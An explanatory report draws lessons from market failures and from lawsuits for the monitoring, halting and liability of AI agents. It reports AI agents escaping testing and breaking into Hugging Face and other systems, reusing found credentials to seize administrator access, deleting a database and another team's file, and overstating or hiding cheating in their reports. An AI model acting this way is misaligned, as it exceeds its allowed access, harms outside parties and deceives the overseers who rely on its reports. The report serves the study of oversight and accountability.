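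High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although hardly anybody wanted to keep the contracts. As prices fell, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading, and people selling shares at any price sometimes got only a penny a share. One lesson investigators drew, reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", which is how easily people can trade without moving the price.

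At 2:45:28pm the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the plunge.

Experts still disagree about what caused the crash. The futures exchange, CME, objected that the fund's contracts made up only about 1% of that day's trading in the E-mini. The fund also sold more than half of them after prices had begun to recover. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), who had a record of every E-mini trade, found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. A trading strategy that is harmless on most days can apparently make a crash worse.

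On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On the day of the crash, he had maintained sell orders worth up to $200 million. But he had switched off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest fall, and Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) concluded that he was unlikely to have caused the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

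Investigators did not mention Sarao in their 2010 report. A spoofer leaves little trace in a list of completed trades, because he cancels the orders that mislead people. An independent trader studying recorded orders from the day of the crash later spotted the pattern and tipped off the CFTC. The exchange had contacted Sarao in 2009 about his orders, but nearly five years passed between the crash and his arrest.

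### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that carried out share orders for other brokers' customers, began using new trading code. A technician had failed to copy the code to one of Knight's eight servers, where the new settings switched on a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. That function could no longer tell when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. The SEC found that Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

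Knight could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to the SEC. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that staff generally did not read the emails when they arrived because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares went, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm accumulated several billion dollars of unwanted positions.

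Once trading began, staff quickly saw that something was badly wrong but did not know why. They first tried to stop the harm by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the harm worse, because the old code then ran on those servers too.

Market exit followed almost at once, as several large brokers stopped sending Knight their orders and its shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days. The losses took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it survived because investors put in $400 million. Knight had become part of a new company, KCG Holdings, by the time the SEC fined it in October 2013, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

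The fine came more than 14 months after the failure and amounted to less than 3% of the loss. Knight had made the bad trades with its own money, so it bore the loss without anyone having to sue. Supporters of liability want AI companies to bear the cost of their errors too, but Knight missed 97 warnings even though its own money was at risk.

### The prices that dealers never quoted

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers on the Nasdaq market earned the spread, which is the difference between the price at which they offered to buy a share and the higher price at which they offered to sell it. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers who set prices independently should often have used odd eighths, such as $20⅛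 or $20⅜, as traders in similar stocks on other exchanges did. Dealers almost never used them for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple.

If dealers don't quote prices in odd eighths of a dollar, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents. If the fair price lies in the middle of the spread, someone who buys 100 shares pays $6.25 more with a 25-cent spread than with a 12.5-cent one. That loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and investors could not tell from their own few trades that dealers were avoiding half the available prices.

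National newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. A follow-up paper by Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz showed that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The press coverage changed a years-old practice within a day, but reporters had a story only because two academics had analysed the dealers' price quotes.

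Christie and Schultz had said only that they could not rule out tacit collusion, and the dealers' defenders answered that people naturally prefer round numbers. But a natural preference was unlikely to disappear overnight among nearly all the dealers in a stock. The Justice Department later obtained recordings of dealers' phone calls and concluded that some had pressured others who narrowed the usual spread. It settled with 24 firms in 1996, and dealers paid investors about $1 billion to end a class action.

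### The cost of speed races

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured a cost that is legal to impose and spread even more thinly. When news changes what a share is worth, existing offers to buy or sell it are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to accept those offers before the firms that made them can cancel. Firms that expect to lose some of these races protect themselves by offering slightly worse prices to everyone.

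A list of completed trades shows who won a race but not whether anyone else took part. Aquilina and his colleagues therefore used about 2.2 billion messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. They counted a race when at least two firms tried to act on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded while another failed. They measured the value of a win by comparing the price of the trade with the market price a few seconds later.

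The study found about one race a minute in the shares of each large company. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. They added about 0.005% to the cost of trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Applied to share markets worldwide, that rate implies a cost of roughly $5 billion a year.

The worldwide figure depends on other exchanges resembling London's in 2015. Fast traders also help keep prices up to date, so not everything they earn is a loss to society. But no investor would have noticed losing 50p or traced the loss to a race lasting a few millionths of a second.

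Both studies support the case for requiring records, provided that someone outside the firms can analyse them. Christie and Schultz used quotes that researchers could buy. Aquilina and O'Neill worked for Britain's financial regulator, which could request the messages from the exchange. The records also had to be complete. The absence of odd eighths would have meant little if many quotes were missing from the data, and researchers could not have detected the races without the failed orders.

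### Halts, limits and a record of every order

After the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges made it easier to halt trading. A market-wide halt already existed, but the fall on 6 May had been too small to trigger it, so they lowered the threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. They also introduced pauses for individual stocks. Under the system that began in 2013, a stock cannot trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

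Trading halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder for traders to value some of the funds. Price-based halts can also miss a fault. When Knight failed, the pauses for individual stocks responded to sharp price changes and did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. They were not designed to detect one broker sending millions of orders by mistake.

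A 2010 SEC rule is meant to catch that kind of error before trades are made. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished for breaking it, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. The SEC had required the right kind of precaution but discovered that Knight lacked it only after the firm had lost the money.

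Halts and limits don't show what went wrong. After the Flash Crash, investigators had to collect records from many exchanges and firms and put them in order. In 2012 the SEC told exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order for US shares and options. It approved the detailed plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in 2020. By 2025 the system had cost more than $500 million to build, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. A 2016 estimate put its running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the budget was more than $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026).

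The firms that pay for the database have disputed its cost. In July 2025, the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group persuaded a court to strike down the funding plan, although the court put its ruling on hold, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported. In March 2026, the SEC approved cuts it expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). One of the cuts lets the exchanges delete data older than three years. A three-year record would not have reached back to the crash if investigators had first looked into Sarao in the year of his arrest.

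Critics also objected to keeping details of so many investors in one place. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* (2026) approved reducing the customer information that the database holds. This improves privacy but may make investigators more dependent on brokers to tell them who placed an order. Full logs of AI agents would raise the same conflict between privacy and investigation.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the 2012 rule, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations and run it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

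The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. That is accurate enough to reconstruct a crash that lasts several minutes. But a typical London speed race was at least 5,000 times shorter than 50 milliseconds, and the researchers could put its messages in order only because a single exchange had recorded them all.

### Stopping an agent and noticing what it does

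A halt limits harm only from the moment it takes effect. If an agent does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total is

*H* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃),

where *t*₁ is the time until someone notices, *t*₂ the time they take to decide what to do, and *t*₃ the time the agent takes to stop. At Knight's rate of loss, a halt that took 35 seconds would cost about $6 million. Each ten minutes spent noticing the problem or deciding how to respond would cost about $100 million.

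OpenAI has made *t*₃ short, at least in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks its research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also meant to stop the output if it fails. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI had taken that long to stop an agent that reached the internet from a training environment.

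For the Hugging Face break-in in July, *t*₁ mattered far more. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended, so even an instant halt then could not have prevented any of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" and has since expanded its monitoring and made it escalate possible problems automatically. OpenAI's staff, like Knight's, had received earlier warnings but had not grasped how serious they were.

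A halt also works only on jobs the company knows about. After the July alert, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down what it believed were all the jobs using the model family involved. It then found another version on 29 July. A central list of running jobs should shorten such a search.

Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left behind, either. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found credentials from the earlier activity in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access. A broker that stops a faulty trading program still has to sell the unwanted shares, but no other program can continue the faulty one's work unless somebody starts it.

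Exchanges save time by letting computers decide when to pause trading. An operator could similarly set automatic limits on how much an agent spends, how many emails it sends in an hour or which websites it contacts. A limit of 100 emails an hour would quickly stop a debt-collection agent that tried to send 10,000, but it would not stop the single email to the wrong man's employer.

Markets have other advantages that the settings where agents work usually lack. The E-mini trades on one exchange, which receives every order and can pause all trading in it. An agent may send an email, log in to a website and upload a file within a minute, using three companies that never compare records and whose clocks may disagree. Knight's losses appeared in its own accounts as they happened, whereas an operator may lose nothing when its agent sends an employer a false accusation. Orders reach an exchange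 through brokers who can identify their customers, but the recipient of an agent's email may be unable to find out who is behind it. Exchanges can also cancel trades, whereas an operator's apology for a false accusation comes after the employer has read it.

The companies that host AI models are the closest equivalent to an exchange, because they receive every request an agent makes to its model. Outside researchers with access to records of those requests could look for choices that agents never make, much as Christie and Schultz noticed prices that dealers never quoted. Suppose AI travel agents built on one model book 50,000 hotel rooms and never choose the cheapest, even though it meets the customer's requirements a third of the time. No customer would find a single booking suspicious, but the pattern would be obvious in the full records if they included the rooms the agents rejected.

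A common record for all agents would take much longer to arrange than access to one company's logs. Brokers began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail eight years after the SEC ordered it. At that pace, a record for agents ordered in 2027 would receive its first data in 2035.

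## What lawsuits against AI companies have revealed

A court can order a company to hand over its internal documents, which reporters and customers cannot do. But somebody has to sue first, and most people who have sued AI companies already knew about the harm. Families had read chat logs, authors published descriptions of training data, and state officials OpenAI's own reports. Their lawsuits have been more useful for showing what the companies knew and did than for detecting harm.

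### What comes out at each stage

A private plaintiff usually has to describe an injury and a plausible link to the defendant before a judge allows discovery. A person who needs the company's records to establish that link may never get them. But many state attorneys general can subpoena a company before suing it.

| Stage | What the public may learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: did the plaintiff suffer a concrete injury? | The victim's account | Harm that has not yet cost anyone anything |
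| Duty: did the company owe the victim reasonable care? | How the company describes its responsibilities | The company's files, if the judge dismisses the case |
| Causation: did the company's conduct lead to the injury? | Expert evidence and rival explanations | Harm to people who did not sue |
| Discovery | Emails, test results and logs that a party files in court | Documents that a judge seals or nobody files |
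| Settlement | Sometimes the amount and any promised changes | Evidence that a trial would have made public |

A judge can dismiss a case before discovery if the defendant had no legal duty to prevent the harm. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff may never find out how OpenAI's systems handled the gunman's conversations.

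According to an article in the National Law Review, people suing over ChatGPT are likely to seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Copyright cases show how much internal documents can reveal. Authors suspected that Meta and Anthropic had trained models on pirated books, but a model's answers do not show where its developer got a book. In early 2025, a court unsealed emails in which Meta employees discussed downloading books from LibGen, a pirate library. That June, a judge in another case found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

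A lawsuit can also stop a company from deleting evidence. In May 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. A similar order could preserve an AI agent's logs, but only those that still existed when somebody sued.

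Much of what companies hand over in lawsuits never becomes public. Judges commonly issue protective orders that let the other side's lawyers read a document but not publish it. Arbitration hides more, because it replaces a public trial with a private hearing. Many companies' terms of service require arbitration. One mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15. But Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim. The man in the debt-collection example accepted no terms, so he should be free to sue in open court if he can find out whom to sue.

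### Families who could read the logs

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her lawsuit centered on her son's conversations with the chatbot. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

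Garcia told the Senate hearing that the company had refused to let even her see her son's last messages because it considered them confidential trade secrets. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury in those cases will see the documents that the companies produced or might have had to produce.

*Raine v. OpenAI* also began with a search of a teenager's phone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his messages and social media for an explanation and found his long conversations with ChatGPT. They sued in August, and counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son.

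OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI has said that these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in a public court, and it filed the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check either side's quotations and counts against the whole record.

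The logs show what ChatGPT wrote to Adam but not why OpenAI designed it to respond that way. In October 2025, his parents added an allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. They could do so before discovery because OpenAI publishes versions of its rules. Discovery could show who made the changes and whether anyone objected.

A San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with 12 similar cases in January 2026, partly so that the families could share discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Sharing lets them investigate questions that no single family could afford to pursue. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*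 reports that Charbel Habib, one of the newest plaintiffs, who lives in Lebanon, counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes these ideas led the boy to think he was bound to suffer.

These parents could see what the chatbot had written because their children had been its users. Outside victims of an AI agent usually don't have the agent's log. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. She was an outside victim, but she knew who was harassing her, and the people around her had received the reports. If an agent had sent the reports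 on a stranger's behalf, she would have had to identify that stranger before she could ask for the log.

Derek Mobley had even less evidence when he sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50am, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that a computer had made the decision. In May 2025, a judge allowed him to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. The court later ordered Workday to provide a list of customers that had turned on certain AI features.

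Mobley had not proved discrimination at that stage, and Workday denies it. But his case shows that a plaintiff can sometimes reach discovery with only circumstantial evidence, such as the timing of an email. An applicant who received the same rejection email at 10am three days later might not have suspected anything. The customer list also helped with attribution, because rejected applicants cannot see which features an employer used.

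### California's case against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

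The state is suing under two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares. As in New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, the state does not have to prove that a particular resident lost money.

The attorney general wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and repay any money or profits it obtained improperly. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the state says agents took against Hugging Face. Even $88 million would be small for OpenAI, so an order to change its testing could matter more.

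Most of the specific incidents in the complaint were public before the state sued.

| Allegation | How it came out |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in in July, and OpenAI named itself five days later |
| Agents used a German wiki | Outside researchers found the edits, and Reuters reported them in September |
| Agents took administrator control of OpenAI systems | OpenAI described this in its technical report |
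| Agents took data from Australian government websites | Public before the suit |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |

The most important new allegation is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 27, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts it at 28. It is unclear how serious the undisclosed incidents were, since an agent can briefly escape a test environment without touching anyone else's systems.

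The state learned the total through its own investigation, before the lawsuit began. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the investigation in September, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. Journalism and voluntary disclosure therefore led to the investigation. A private plaintiff would have had to sue before demanding the total.

The complaint may also draw on warnings that OpenAI sent to other organisations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The employees could not have detected this themselves, and their employers may have learned of it only from OpenAI.

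The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If OpenAI did withhold the details, the state learned how many incidents there were but little about most of them. A judge can now order the company to produce more.

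*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

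Discovery could settle a disagreement about how OpenAI learned of the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI says in its technical report that its staff traced the break-in after an internal alert. The answer would show whether Hugging Face alone detected the harm or OpenAI's monitoring helped. Emails and alert records from July could show which account is right. In early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old, and defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond to a complaint, so discovery had had little time to add anything.

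Other states have relied on OpenAI's disclosures. Eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT is safe, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the suits also raise concerns about rogue agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. These states would have had less to cite if OpenAI had published nothing, which is one reason voluntary disclosure may not last.

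### Who is legally responsible for an agent's actions

A lawsuit can reveal a lot and still fail if no law makes anyone responsible. Victims of a computer break-in can sue under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they must prove intent. OpenAI's staff asked agents to complete a hacking test, and nobody has shown that the staff intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

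A model's written plan to break into a system is not evidence that an employee wanted it to do so. A plaintiff could argue that a company has accepted the consequences if it knows its agents are escaping and continues anyway. That might show recklessness, but expecting some agents to escape is different from intending one to enter a particular company's computers. California avoided this problem by suing over OpenAI's business practices.

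In ordinary use, the developer and the operator are usually different companies, and each can blame the other. If the debt-collection agent emails the wrong man's employer, the collection firm can say that the developer's model confused two people with the same name. The developer can reply that the firm should have checked names against addresses before letting the agent send emails. The man would need documents from both companies to know which account was right, because the firm may have the debtor's file and the agent's instructions, while the developer has records of the model's tests and perhaps of its reasoning.

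In at least one simple case, a tribunal has made the operator pay. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt recovered about C$800. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and knew whose website he was on, so he did not have to trace the error to an operator.

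The law professor Ryan Calo expects American courts to apply negligence law, which may leave some victims without compensation. Suppose the collection firm has tested its agent thoroughly and checks the agent's work in every reasonable way, but the agent still sends one email in 100,000 to the wrong employer. If it sends a million emails, it will harm about ten people, and none of them can win a negligence claim because the firm was not careless. The harder agents are to predict, the easier it may be for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did. This is why California insists that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and why OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned.

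### American proposals and the new European rules

Several members of Congress want to change who pays. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a liability bill. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted another that would impose strict liability, so the ten people in the example would no longer have to show that anybody was careless. An earlier bill, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. To deal with split responsibility, it would make operators liable as developers if they substantially change a system or deliberately misuse it. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

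Strict liability would make lawsuits easier to win, but they might reveal less about how a company behaved. Someone who sues for negligence has to investigate what the company knew and what precautions it rejected. If those questions no longer decide the case, a judge may allow fewer demands for internal emails, and the company has more reason to settle quickly. That would help victims, but researchers and regulators could lose a source of information. Requiring companies to report incidents would help replace it.

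The European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for software and names AI systems as products. Member states must write its rules into national law, which cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm still has to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them.

The directive also helps people obtain evidence. Many European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. Under the new rules, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

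- the company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Another rule, aimed at complex products such as AI, applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

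Deleting an agent's logs could therefore make it harder for a company to defend itself, which gives companies a reason to keep them. The rules help less when someone never learns that a product was involved, because they cannot present a plausible claim. The directive also covers only certain damage to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of non-professional data. The wrongly accused man could not claim for lost wages or a damaged reputation alone, and Hugging Face could not claim at all because it is a company.

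The directive also does not cover internal tests. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market, and the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face were not on sale. So the nine testing incidents in the count of 13 would probably not have given anyone a claim under these rules. The European Commission had proposed a companion law on negligence claims involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

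### Whether the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour

Supporters of liability can answer that a count of filed cases doesn't include the harm that the threat of a lawsuit prevents, because nobody sues over an agent that a company fixed before it caused harm.

Car accidents provide some of the best evidence that the threat of lawsuits deters harm. Some American states adopted no-fault insurance, which limits injured people's right to sue the driver responsible. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared states over nearly three decades and found that reducing drivers' liability led to more traffic deaths, which suggests that many drivers were more careful when they could be sued. But a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a driver the victim can identify. Drivers might fear lawsuits much less if victims couldn't tell who had hit them.

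AI companies have changed their products after people sued. In September 2025, the month after the Raines filed their case, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies also faced bad publicity and questions from officials, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the changes.

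These changes came after serious injuries, but the defenders' argument is about what companies do beforehand. OpenAI's framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour might be a better example, because the company published it in September 2026, two months before California sued over its agents. By then, however, the break-in had happened, and Congress, reporters and state officials were asking questions. Nobody outside the company can tell how much its lawyers' advice contributed.

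OpenAI's conduct that summer also shows the limits of deterrence. The company had been defending itself against injury suits for almost a year when it resumed security tests in July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Those suits concerned conversations with users, so the testing team may have had little reason to expect a suit over an agent's escape. Since the October and November suits, every developer has had reason to expect one, at least if the escape is discovered.

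## What complaints and departing customers can reveal

Complaining costs less than suing, and a customer can leave a company without proving anything to a court. But complaints and departures reveal a bad agent only if its customers complain or leave more often than a good agent's customers do. Suppose 5% of a good agent's customers cancel each month. If a bad agent makes obvious mistakes and 15% of its customers cancel, an operator with 1,000 customers loses about 150 of them instead of 50. If the mistakes are hard to see and 5.2% cancel, it loses about 52. Chance alone often changes the monthly figure by seven or more, so the operator couldn't distinguish two extra departures from normal variation.

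### Work that customers cannot check

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A patient, for example, cannot tell whether the appendix a surgeon removed was diseased. Car repairs pose the same problem because, as *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out, new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. The mechanic usually both diagnoses the fault and repairs it, and can recommend unnecessary work with little risk of discovery.

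The fear of losing customers limits this kind of fraud but does not end it. In a simple version of the argument, a garage gains *g* from an unnecessary repair. The customer finds out with probability *d* and then takes away future business worth *V*. Cheating pays if

*g* > *d* × *V*.

If the repair brings in $100 and the customer's future business is worth $2,000, cheating pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 5%.

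Some of an agent's work is easy to check, such as whether it booked a hotel room. Contract reviews, searches for security flaws and research summaries are harder to check, and the agent itself reports how well the work went. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results.

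Epoch could see this because it had the human method for comparison. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. Those researchers then judged the agents' two papers and rejected both. Customers rarely have the answer in advance, because if they did, they would have little reason to pay an agent for it.

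Asking the agent is not a reliable check either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, consider a confident wrong number worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

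Customers who know the work can judge it better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks its own staff do, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. But a small firm may buy an agent because nobody there can do the work, which also leaves the firm unable to check it.

Such a firm could pay an expert to check a sample. If an agent misreports 4% of its jobs, an expert who checks 25 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false report. If the agent misreports 0.8%, the chance is about 18%. The expert must look at the work itself, because an agent's summary may repeat the error. After Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, it wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

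### Satisfied customers and injured strangers

Even a customer who can judge the work perfectly may have no reason to complain about harm to somebody else. The AI safety company Gray Swan asked an agent to free space in storage shared by several software teams. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A real user would have seen the extra space and might have rated the agent highly.

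Suppose the debt-collection firm's agent earns it an extra $2 per letter, but one letter in 1,000 reaches the wrong man's employer and costs him $10,000. Each letter then costs strangers an average of $10, five times what the firm gains. The firm will still renew its subscription unless the victims can make it pay for the harm. A vendor with a more reckless agent might even keep more customers if the agent recovers debts faster.

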